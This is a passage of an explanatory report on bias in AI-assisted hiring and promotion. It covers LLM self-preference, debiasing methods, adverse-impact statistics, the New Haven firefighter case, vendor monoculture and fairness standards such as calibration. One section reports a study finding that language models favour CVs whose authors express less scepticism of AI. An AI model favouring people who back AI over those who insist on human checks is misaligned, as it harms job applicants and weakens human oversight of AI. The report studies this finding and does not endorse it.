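Xu and colleagues tried two remedies: telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, and combining its vote with those of two much smaller models.

| Model | Bias towards its own text | After the instruction | After the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

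Voting appears to reduce bias, but much of the reduction may come from added noise. If two coin flips replaced the small models, the large model's choice would win only three times in four. That alone would halve both its bias and its advantage over chance in picking the better summary. An employer would need to check that voting still identifies good candidates.

A candidate's stated attitude to AI can also affect which CV a language model prefers. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the introductions of 566 CVs to express different attitudes to AI, while keeping the qualifications the same. All seven models tested preferred a neutral version, which mentioned using AI without taking a side, to a sceptical one, which politely stressed checking AI's work and leaving decisions to people. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the neutral version won 72 percentage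 points more often than it lost.

Some models preferred the neutral version to one that expressed strong trust in AI, so they did not consistently reward enthusiasm. The models also tended to prefer CVs that mentioned AI to those that didn't, even for jobs such as chef. Comparing otherwise equal CVs exaggerates how much attitudes matter in practice, and Mao and colleagues found that real differences in qualifications limited the effect. An employer such as Mimecast, which grades staff on their use of AI, might want to favour enthusiasts, but most employers probably don't want to screen out people for saying they check AI's work.

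### What reduces group bias

Telling a model to be fair does little to reduce bias in realistic tests. Hoffstedde and colleagues instructed their models to ignore names and sex, but the preference for women did not meaningfully change. Karvonen and Marks tried four warnings against bias and still found gaps of up to 12 points. Asking for reasons doesn't reliably help either. In Tan and colleagues' study, the average gap between groups rose slightly when models had to explain their choices. Karvonen and Marks found that the explanations sounded neutral even when the decisions were biased.

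Removing names works much better when the name is the source of the bias. In the Japanese study, it eliminated nearly all of the preference for women, but the text that replaced the names unexpectedly triggered GPT-4o's safety filter, and the model refused 42% of requests. Removing names could not have reduced the bias in the Singapore study, because its CVs had no names.

Karvonen and Marks got the best results by changing the model's internal calculations. They compared the numbers inside a model when it read about Black and White people, or about men and women, and found the direction in which these numbers differed. While the model was evaluating a CV, they shifted its numbers along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually to below 1, with only a small loss in general ability. It also worked when the only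 clue to race was the applicant's college. But employers can do this only if they have access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial chatbots.

A model trained on a firm's own ratings needs better labels. Sengamedu and Pham (*FAIRLABEL*, 2023) developed a program at Amazon that looks for biased labels and changes them. On artificial data, 86.7% of its corrections were right, compared with 71.9% for a simpler method. They could calculate these percentages only because they knew the true labels, which an employer doesn't know.

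If the work itself doesn't reveal who did it, a firm could remove the names and have several people re-mark a sample. In the example of groups A and B, the new marks would show that both groups deserved 3.5, and the firm could then correct the old ratings before training the model. This would not help if B had received worse assignments, because the new markers would be judging the results of those assignments.

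## Unequal selection rates between groups

An employer can always count how many people it promotes from each group, even if it never finds out how biased its old ratings are. In the usual check in the United States, the employer uses these counts to calculate each group's selection rate, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. The ratio shows whether a protected group's rate is substantially lower, which is the test for adverse impact.

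Federal agencies set a numerical threshold for "substantially" in 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 80%, as evidence of adverse impact, but not a higher ratio. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, so a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

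### When the two tests disagree

Suppose a firm promotes 60 of 120 candidates from group A and 14 of 40 from group B. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, so the impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70, and the firm fails the four-fifths rule.

The usual statistical check, the two-proportion z-test, measures how easily chance could produce such a gap if both groups had the same prospects. The firm promoted 74 of 160 people overall, or 46.25%, so the typical size of a chance gap between groups of 120 and 40 is √(0.4625 × 0.5375 × (1/120 + 1/40)) = 0.091. The actual gap is 0.15, which gives z = 0.15 / 0.091, or about 1.65. Researchers usually call a gap significant when z reaches 1.96, because chance would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in 20. Chance would produce a gap at least as large as this firm's about one time in ten, so the gap is not significant by this test.

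The tests disagree because the ratio measures only the size of the gap, while z also depends on the number of people. With ten times as many candidates and the same rates, z would be 5.2. An employer that promoted 5,000 of 10,000 people in one group and 4,500 of 10,000 in another would have a ratio of 0.90 and a z of 7.1. It would pass the four-fifths rule even though the gap is almost certainly not due to chance.

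The ratio varies widely by chance in small groups. Two more promotions in group B would have raised the firm's ratio to exactly 0.80. If everyone in both groups had the same 46% chance of promotion, B's rate would still fall below four-fifths of A's about one time in seven. If everyone had a 10% chance, this would happen about 35% of the time. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) also found in simulations, reported in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, that the rule often signals adverse impact when the groups do not differ.

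The z-test has the opposite weakness, since a small firm can treat a group badly for years without z reaching 1.96 in any single round of promotions. Combining rounds makes a persistent disparity easier to detect. Three rounds like the one above would give a combined z of about 2.9.

### How the cut-off changes the ratio

The ratio also depends on how many people the employer selects. Suppose two groups' test scores each follow a bell curve, and group A's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher than group B's (d = 0.2). The table shows how the ratio changes as the employer raises the pass mark.

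| Share of A who pass | Share of B who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.0% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 42.1% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.58 |

The test and the people are the same in every row. The ratio falls because a small difference in group averages matters most at the extremes of a bell curve. A firm could therefore pass the four-fifths rule in a year when it promotes half its candidates and fail in a year when it promotes a tenth, without changing how it judges people. Promotions to senior jobs, where places are scarce, tend to be near the bottom of the table.

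In the top row, 10% of A and 14% of B fail. If the employer dismisses everyone who fails, members of B are 40% more likely than members of A to lose their jobs, even though the ratio of the groups' retention rates, 0.96, looks harmless.

A high cut-off also makes the gap harder to confirm. With 200 people in each group, the z-statistic for the difference in pass rates is about 1.6 when half of group A passes and only 1.1 when a tenth does, even though the ratio of the pass rates is worse at the higher cut-off.

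Hiring in stages can also hide a gap. If a CV screen and an interview each select one group at 0.88 times the rate of another, both steps pass the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77, which fails it.

### The New Haven firefighters

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) describes the process. The city's contract with the firefighters' union gave a written exam 60% of the weight and an oral exam 40%. The city paid a consultancy $100,000 to design both. The consultants interviewed officers, rode along with them and surveyed them about the job, deliberately including extra minority firefighters. Candidates had three months to study the source material, and two of the three assessors on each oral panel belonged to minority groups.

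The table gives the results, with ratios and z calculated against the white candidates.

| Exam and group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant, white | 43 | 25 | 58% | | |
| Lieutenant, black | 19 | 6 | 32% | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| Lieutenant, Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20% | 0.34 | 2.5 |
| Captain, white | 25 | 16 | 64% | | |
| Captain, black | 8 | 3 | 38% | 0.59 | 1.3 |
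| Captain, Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 38% | 0.59 | 1.3 |

Every ratio is far below four-fifths, although with so few candidates only one gap is clearly larger than chance might produce. The gaps were wider among the top scorers. The city's "rule of three" required it to fill each vacancy with one of the top three remaining scorers, so only the top ten could compete for the eight lieutenant jobs then open, and all ten were white. Of the nine who could compete for the seven captain jobs, seven were white and two were Hispanic.

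Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. The city threw the results out. A group of white and Hispanic firefighters who had passed then sued, and won by five votes to four. The majority held that the city had intentionally discriminated by rejecting the results because the higher scorers were white. The city could justify that only with "a strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost an adverse impact case if it had used the results.

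The pass rates alone did not provide that basis. An employer can defend a test with adverse impact by showing that the job requires what the test measures. It then loses only if it refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. The city argued that it had such alternatives, and there was testimony that weighting the two exams differently would have let it consider black candidates for the open jobs. But the Supreme Court found no evidence that the 60/40 split was arbitrary or that the other weighting would have been equally valid. A looser reading of the rule of three would have amounted to adjusting scores by race, which the Civil Rights Act forbids. The evidence for replacing the written exam with simulated job tasks was thin and contradictory.

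There is little reason to expect a weighting set by a union contract to be the most valid one. If the city had studied the question before the exams, it might have been able to show that another weighting was as good. Once it had seen the results, any change to the formula also meant choosing between known winners and losers.

### Four million applications through one vendor

New Haven had 118 candidates, whereas *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The vendor pymetrics had screened all the applicants using online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in that role from those of random people in its database.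 The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. Each position drew 2,404 applications on average, so a human was unlikely to read an application from someone who wasn't recommended.

Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio between groups, Black to White, is 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. The vendor's researchers had earlier reported a similar result.

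Bommasani and colleagues then looked at each position separately, which is how US agencies apply the rule to employers. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 met both conditions. Because testing hundreds of positions is bound to produce some false alarms, they applied a correction that limits these to about 5% of the positions flagged. That left 82 positions, or 10.6% of the 772. The figures were 5.3% for Asian applicants, 0.8% for Hispanic applicants and 0.5% for White applicants.

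The 82 flagged positions attracted a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If Black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have advanced.

Pooling hid this because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The average looks fair, but that doesn't help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance. Vendors therefore have a reason to prefer pooled figures, and employers should ask for figures for the job they are filling.

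About 60% of applicants had no race on record, so the study probably missed some positions with adverse impact. It also had no data on job performance, so it can't show whether the models picked good employees or whether equally accurate models with smaller gaps were available. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that pymetrics' owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment.

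### When many employers share an algorithm

The same data include people who applied for several jobs through one vendor, Pymetrics. It stored game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so an applicant's second employer usually saw a score based on the same results. Some employers also shared a model. Of applicants who tried four positions, 10% were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who tried ten. If each model had rejected people independently at the average rate of 41.8%, these figures would have been about 3% and one in 6,000. The researchers' baseline, which uses the actual rate for each position, is also significantly lower than the observed figures.

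For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Kline and colleagues had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as they would be if the firms had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of repeated rejections in their own data may be distinctive to relying on a single vendor.

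The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants vary, and employers that share no software will still tend to reject the same weak ones. Some of the excess must come from these shared rejections, and the study can't separate them from the effect of sharing a vendor.

When the researchers had pymetrics run a sample of applicants through 495 models, every applicant got recommendations from at least 52 of them. But applicants apply to only some jobs. If they applied at random to jobs that similar people had tried, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent.

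Critics say that algorithms shared between employers shut people out of work. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that sharing an algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. If both rank them Ann, Ben, Cal, the first firm hires Ann, the second hires Ben, and Cal goes without a job. If the second firm instead ranks Cal first, it hires Cal, and Ben goes without. Either way one person has no job, and in the first case the second firm hired Ben even though the first had rejected him.

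Hedden and Raghavan argue that a group isn't necessarily safer when firms use 90 different algorithms than when they all share one. All 90 are unlikely to be biased against the same people, but a group can miss out without being at the bottom of any list, because someone whom every firm ranks second may get no offer. Sharing one algorithm is worse if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, but if none is, only separate algorithms could leave a whole group without jobs. Hedden and Raghavan see no obvious reason to think either assumption is more realistic.

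Their reply rebuts the claim that shared algorithms raise overall unemployment. It applies less well to screening, because in their main example each firm goes down its list until it fills the job, whereas a pymetrics model applied a fixed cut-off. They also accept that searches may fail when every firm pursues the same candidates.

Hedden and Raghavan are more persuaded by an argument about information. Separate algorithms make different mistakes, so a good candidate whom one underrates can still be rated highly by another. In a model by Peng and Garg, the probability that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 1 as the number of independent algorithms grows. A single algorithm may also keep choosing familiar kinds of candidates, so employers never learn how others would have done. Averaging many algorithms into one could recover much of this benefit, though Hedden and Raghavan are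 unsure whether that is practical. Without averaging, if a shared algorithm underrates someone, every employer using it makes the same mistake, and a slightly worse candidate gets the job.

### Validity, diversity and ways to improve both

Employers would like a score that predicts performance well and selects each group at similar rates. Measures that predict well often have large score gaps between groups, so improving prediction can make selection rates less equal, and making the rates more equal can weaken prediction. The size of this tradeoff depends on the measures used.

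In an invented example, a written test has a validity of 0.40 and a d of 0.8 between groups A and B, and an interview has a validity of 0.35 and a d of 0.2. The two scores correlate at 0.3 within each group. If the employer puts them on the same scale and weights the test 60% and the interview 40%, the composite's standard deviation is √(0.6² + 0.4² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.815. Its validity is (0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.35) / 0.815 = 0.47, and its d is (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) / 0.815 = 0.69. The last column of the table assumes that a fifth of group A passes.

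| Weights, written and interview | Validity | d | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 60/40 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 50/50 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| 30/70 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 0/100 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Adding the interview to the written test improves both validity and the ratio, so an employer that uses only the test can add the interview without a trade-off. Moving from 60/40 to 50/50 sacrifices almost none of the performance gain from selecting on the composite. At 30/70 the employer loses about 7% of that gain, and the ratio is still only 0.49. No weighting of these two measures brings the ratio to four-fifths. The trade-off may be milder than employers used to think, since Sackett and colleagues' revised estimates put less weight on ability tests.

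Score banding is used because small differences in scores are mostly noise. If a test has a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.84, one person's score has a typical error of 10 × √(1 − 0.84) = 4 points, and the difference between two people's scores has a typical error of 4 × √2 = 5.7 points. Two scores must therefore differ by about 11 points (1.96 × 5.7) for the gap to be statistically significant. An employer can treat everyone within 11 points of the top scorer as equal and choose among them on other grounds.

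A lottery within the band raises the ratio only slightly. In the earlier example with a d of 0.2, taking the top tenth of A gave a ratio of 0.69. If the band instead covers the top fifth of A, and the employer picks half the people in it at random, the ratio rises to 0.74. But the average score of those picked from A falls from 1.75 standard deviations above the group's average to 1.40, which loses about a fifth of the test's benefit. A score difference too small to be significant between two people still adds up over many hires. Choosing on another valid measure, such as experience with the equipment, would lose less of the test's benefit than a lottery. Choosing by race within the band would raise the ratio much more, but it is intentional discrimination.

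An employer or vendor using a trained model can search for a less discriminatory version. Many sets of weights often predict almost equally well, as 60/40 and 50/50 do in the table, and a model with hundreds of features has far more such sets. The developer trains many versions, discards those that predict clearly worse, and keeps whichever of the rest has the smallest gap. This can narrow the gap with little loss of accuracy, but only if the gap stays small among real applicants. Pymetrics aimed to remove adverse impact from every model, and researchers in a study it funded confirmed that it had trained seven models with this constraint. Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact in use. One plausible reason is that applicants for a particular job differ from the people in the vendor's test data, so an employer needs to repeat the check on its own applicants.

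All these methods rely on measured validity, so label bias in the ratings can lead the search to discard the fairer model.

### Whether an unequal rate is itself unfair

The legal dispute is over what an employer has to explain when its selection rates differ between groups. Hardly anyone argues that every difference is unfair. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high-school education or a pass on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded more black workers. The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the justices still ruled against the company because Congress cared about the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation". On this view, an unequal rate is unfair unless the job justifies it.

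The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the US Justice Department that advises other agencies on the law, makes the opposing case in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion holds that the law guarantees equal treatment, not equal results, so an unequal rate matters only as evidence that the employer probably discriminated on purpose. It notes that almost every job requirement has a lower pass rate for some group. Using New Haven as its main example, it argues that if employers had to defend every requirement, many would find it cheaper to balance the numbers by race, which is itself discrimination.

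The Office of Legal Counsel also objects to how much proof the 1978 Guidelines demand. One kind of validity study requires 34 essential items of documentation. The Office would presume that aptitude tests and diplomas are job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. The agency that enforces US employment discrimination law is preparing to withdraw the Guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

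The arithmetic of cut-offs supports part of this argument. A ratio that falls from 0.84 to 0.69 because the employer has fewer jobs to fill can't directly measure unfairness. Equal rates don't prove fairness, since bias can cancel out a real advantage, as it may have done for the French cashiers. The fear of quotas is also reasonable, because adjusting the numbers takes much less work than finding out whether a test is any good.

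Bias is worth looking for even when nobody intended it. A model can learn label bias from old ratings without anyone meaning it to, and an employer can copy a diploma requirement from an old job advertisement without thinking about race. The applicant still loses the job, and the employer loses a good worker. Presuming that tests are job-related is also generous, because validity varies widely even for the same hiring method.

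An unequal selection rate is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of unfairness. The investigation should examine why the employer adopted the requirement and whether it predicts performance. Checking whether it predicts performance takes data on how people performed after the employer selected them. This check should include calibration, which means that a given score corresponds to the same chance of success in each group.

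## When a score predicts equally well for every group

A calibrated score can still overlook a much larger share of the capable people in one group than in another. Suppose a firm gives 100 candidates for promotion from group A and 100 from group B either a high or a low score. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers would succeed in the new job, but 50 members of A score high and only 20 members of B do. If the firm promotes only the high scorers, it passes over 10 of the 50 people in A who would have succeeded and 16 of the 32 in B.

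| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored high | 50 | 20 |
| Scored high and would succeed | 40 | 16 |
| Scored low | 50 | 80 |
| Scored low and would succeed | 10 | 16 |
| All who would succeed | 50 | 32 |

If the firm promotes all the high scorers, 80% of those promoted from each group will succeed. But it will pass over 20% of the capable people in A (10 of 50) and 50% of those in B (16 of 32). Researchers have argued since the 1960s about which of these comparisons shows whether a score is fair.

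### Three standards

T. Anne Cleary, a researcher at the US Educational Testing Service, proposed a rule that is best known from a 1968 article but already appears in *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966). To apply it, a researcher fits a single line that predicts everyone's later performance from their test scores. The test is biased if the predictions for one group are consistently too high or too low. For example, the line might predict a performance rating of 3.4 for people who score 70. If members of B who score 70 average 3.6, and those with other scores also perform better than predicted, the test underpredicts B's performance.

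Cleary applied the rule to the SAT, a US college admissions test, at three colleges with black and white students. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) reports that Cleary identified students' race partly from class photographs and found little evidence that the test was biased in predicting their grades.

Calibration similarly requires each score to mean the same chance of success in every group. The promotion score is calibrated because a high score means an 80% chance in both groups and a low score means a 20% chance. It also passes Cleary's rule. With more than two scores, a straight line can predict a group's average correctly and still be wrong at particular scores, so calibration is the more detailed check.

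A check for equal error rates starts from how people would turn out rather than from their scores. Among those who would succeed, the same share of each group should have scored low, and among those who would fail, the same share should have scored high. The promotion score violates both conditions. It gives low scores to 20% of the people in A who would succeed and 50% of those in B, and high scores to 20% of the people in A who would fail (10 of 50) but only 6% of those in B (4 of 68).

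If a score has several levels, the promoted members of two groups can succeed at different rates even when the score is calibrated. Suppose group A has 50 promoted people, 30 with a 95% chance of success and 20 with a 65% chance, while group B has 20, five with a 95% chance and 15 with a 65% chance. If the score is calibrated, about 83% of A's promoted people will succeed, compared with 73% of B's. An employer that checked calibration by comparing these rates might conclude that it had been too generous to B, even though it used the same cut-off for everyone.

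### Why the standards conflict

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) recounts the dispute. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The software's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high rating predicted reoffending equally well for both races. Both claims were true of the data, in which 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

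Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected. Let p be the share of a group who would succeed, v the success rate among its high scorers, and m the share of its capable people who score low. The share of those who would fail but score high is then

p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m).

In the promotion example, the formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for A and 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 6% for B. Even if v and m were the same in both groups, the results would differ because p differs, unless every high scorer succeeded or every capable person scored low.

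Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores with any number of levels. They treat each score as a probability, so a high score here is 0.8 and a low one is 0.2. If the scores are calibrated, a group's scores must add up to the number of its members who would succeed. Group A's scores add up to 50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = 50, and group B's add up to 20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.2 = 32.

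Now suppose the score also treats capable people alike, so that their average score is y in both groups, and that people who would fail average x in both groups. Then:

- A: 50y + 50x = 50
- B: 32y + 68x = 32

The equation for A gives y = 1 − x. Putting that into the equation for B gives 32 + 36x = 32, so x = 0 and y = 1. Prediction must therefore be perfect, with a score of 1 for everyone who would succeed and 0 for everyone who would fail. If the groups had the same share of capable people, the two equations would be identical and have other solutions.

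The standards conflict whenever groups' success rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all the standards only if prediction is nearly perfect or the success rates are nearly equal. Both results hold whether software or a panel of managers produces the scores.

### What studies of employment tests have found

Personnel psychologists have mostly used Cleary's rule, under which a test biased against minority workers would underpredict their performance. Most studies have found either no difference or overprediction. *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2010) describes this as an established conclusion in the field, then argues that the evidence for it is weak.

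Suppose group B averages 0.8 standard deviations below group A on a test with a validity of 0.3. The test then predicts that B's average performance will be 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 standard deviations below A's. If the actual gap is 0.30, the test overpredicts B's performance by 0.06. If the actual gap is 0.10, the test underpredicts it by 0.14.

Aguinis and colleagues object that the usual statistical procedure often misses differences in slope, that is, cases where a test separates strong from weak performers better in one group than in the other. If the line relating scores to performance is steeper for group B, a common line can be right about B on average but underpredict the performance of its highest scorers. Most validity studies have only about 100 people, far too few to detect a difference in slope. Even a study with 17,020 white and 1,212 black workers had about a 10% chance of detecting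 a slope difference of the size it observed.

Their other objection is that noise in a test causes overprediction that looks like a real difference between the groups. Suppose A averages 60 on a test with a reliability of 0.8, and B averages 50. If someone from A scores 60, the best estimate of their true score is 60. Someone from B with the same score is more likely to have been lucky, so the best estimate of their true score is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58. People from B will therefore perform slightly worse on average than people from A with the same test score, even if people with the same true score perform equally well in both groups. In simulations where true scores predicted performance equally well in both groups, the procedure detected a difference in 9% of samples instead of the intended 5%.

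This objection explains some of the overprediction but doesn't eliminate it. Employers have only the noisy scores, which overpredict B's performance by Cleary's definition. A more reliable test would reduce the overprediction.

Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, avoided the disputed procedure by calculating the gap from pooled estimates, much as in the example above. They found that ability tests still typically overpredict black workers' job performance in both simple and complex jobs, whether or not the slopes differ.

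The evidence on Hispanic workers is less settled. In 2020 Berry and colleagues found that tests underpredicted their performance by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. In *Challenging conclusions about predictive bias*, Sackett, Zhang and Berry (2023) took the test gap, the performance gap and the validity from the same 119 studies, and found overprediction of 0.04 to 0.20. The results differ partly because correcting for range restriction can increase the predicted gap and make underprediction more likely.

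Two papers also reached different but compatible conclusions from the same college data. Aguinis and Culpepper (2024), in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, compared black and white students in 247 college entry cohorts. In every cohort, a model with different slopes and intercepts for the two groups fitted best. They report that Dahlke and Sackett (2022), in *On the assessment of predictive bias in selection systems*, concluded that the bias is small and consists of overprediction. The best-fitting model shows that the two groups' prediction lines differ, but not that they differ by much or that the test underpredicts. Both papers also concern college grades, which are a poor guide to job performance.

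There is fairly good evidence that ability tests do not generally underpredict black workers' rated performance. But the studies can't rule out bias in the ratings. In the earlier example, the test overpredicted B's performance by 0.06 when the recorded gap was 0.30. If managers had underrated B by 0.10, the true gap would be 0.20, and the test would underpredict B's performance by 0.04.

### Which standard suits promotion

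The case for calibration is that it treats people with equal prospects equally. The psychologist Robert Guion argued in 1966 that discrimination is unfair when people with the same probability of success on the job have different probabilities of being hired. Calibration also removes a reason for managers to discount one group's scores. If a high score meant an 80% chance of success in group A but only 60% in group B, a manager who wanted the best person would have reason to prefer group A's high scorers.

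However, a score can be calibrated even if the employer makes little effort to find capable people. Suppose the firm stopped assessing B and gave all 100 members a score of 32%, their average chance of success. That score would be accurate for the group, but a cut-off of 50% would exclude all 32 capable people in it.

Cleary's rule also has the awkward consequence that a less valid test needs a larger score gap between groups to count as unbiased, as the psychologist Richard Darlington noticed in 1971. If two groups' performance differs by 0.3 standard deviations, a test with a validity of 0.5 passes the rule when its score gap is 0.6 standard deviations, while a test with a validity of 0.25 needs a gap of 1.2. With the larger gap, fewer members of the lower-scoring group will pass a high cut-off.

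Equal error rates protect capable employees. In the promotion example, someone who would succeed has an 80% chance of promotion in group A and a 50% chance in group B. The capable person in B is worse off even though high scores mean the same thing in both groups. Nancy Cole proposed in 1973 that people who can do the job should have the same chance of selection in every group. Computer scientists now call this equality of opportunity.

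The firm has to decide before it knows who would succeed. Suppose it has 70 jobs and wants to miss the same share of capable people in each group, using only these scores. It would have to promote about 36 or 37 of A's high scorers, all 20 of B's, and 13 or 14 of B's low scorers. About 13 people with an 80% chance of success would lose their places to people with a 20% chance. Successful promotions would fall from 56 to about 48. In the United States, setting different cut-offs by race would also be illegal.

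Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* that a model trained to equalise selection rates will almost always break Cleary's rule, unless an ordinary model would already have met the target. This holds even if every input is unbiased. The model can't use race directly, so it gives extra credit for features that are more common among minority candidates, and minority candidates whose files resemble those of the majority get less credit. In one simulation, the model rejected more than a fifth of the minority candidates whom an ordinary model would have selected.

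By the mid-1970s some researchers had concluded that the choice between the standards depends on values and so can't be made by formula. Melvin Novick and Nancy Petersen proposed that employers state how good or bad each outcome is, then make the decisions with the best expected result. In the promotion example, four in five low scorers would fail, so promoting one would be worthwhile only if passing over a capable person were more than four times as bad as promoting someone who fails. An employer could reasonably believe this is true for a trainee post, but probably not for an airline captain's job.

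Calibration is the better standard for choosing between individual candidates, provided the employer has assessed every group with equal care. Without calibration, the employer knowingly treats people with the same prospects differently. Error rates are still worth estimating because they show where better information would help most. If the firm improved its score so that 95% of high scorers and 5% of low scorers would succeed, and the number of capable people in each group stayed the same, it would miss only 5% of the capable people in A and 11% in B. A firm can often get better information before a promotion by giving more of its staff a chance to lead a project.

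### When only promoted people have outcomes

The table at the start includes how unpromoted people would have performed, which no firm would know. If the firm promotes the 70 high scorers, it can observe that 40 of 50 succeed in A and 16 of 20 in B. It can't observe how the 130 low scorers would have performed, so it can't calculate how many capable people it missed.

The firm can't fully check calibration either. Suppose 40% of B's low scorers would succeed, not 20%. The score would then underpredict their performance, and the firm would miss 32 of B's 48 capable people, or two thirds. Its records would look exactly the same as if the rate were 20%, so a model trained on them wouldn't reveal the error.

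Managers sometimes promote a few low scorers, but those people are rarely typical. If managers choose five whom they know to be excellent and four succeed, we learn little about the other low scorers. Range restriction also weakens Cleary's rule by making a difference in slope harder to detect.

Even the outcomes the firm observes give only an imprecise estimate of each group's success rate. With 16 successes among 20 promoted people, B's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) warns that estimates of calibration can also be biased, which is a particular problem when the groups differ in size.

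A firm could learn more by choosing some low scorers at random for temporary posts at the higher level. But it would need about 80 low scorers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 40%. Group A has only 50, so even this firm, with 200 candidates, would have to combine several rounds of promotions.

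## Whether a formula is fairer than a manager's judgement

Trial promotions would improve a firm's data, but the firm would still have to choose whether a formula or a manager decides who gets the job. The argument for a formula is that it uses the same weights for every candidate. A manager can give one candidate's experience a lot of weight and another's very little, and so can favour a group, knowingly or not. If the formula's inputs are no more biased than the manager's judgement was, replacing the manager should make decisions fairer.

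Using a formula to limit managers' discretion may not make decisions fairer. Bias can affect employees' performance before anyone evaluates it, as it did when biased supermarket managers caused minority cashiers to work more slowly. Managers may also overrule the formula, and the records behind it can be more biased than the manager it replaces. Much of the research that supports formulas measures how well they predict performance or how long new staff stay, and a firm could improve on both while treating one group as badly as before.

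### How well formulas and experts predict

Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies that compared two ways of using the same information about a person. In the mechanical method, a formula combines test results, interview marks and other facts, while in the holistic method an expert or panel weighs them and gives an overall judgement. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with later outcomes.

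| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Students' grade averages | 0.58 | 0.48 |

If predictions and performance follow a bell curve, about 65% of the people in the formula's top half will also be in the top half on job performance, compared with 59% of those in the experts' top half. The experts had the advantage of knowing the jobs and organisations, and they often had more information than the formula used. Some of the formulas also had an advantage, because researchers had tested them on the same people used to set their weights. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this, and their strictest correction removed the formula's lead for two of the outcomes they studied but never reversed it.

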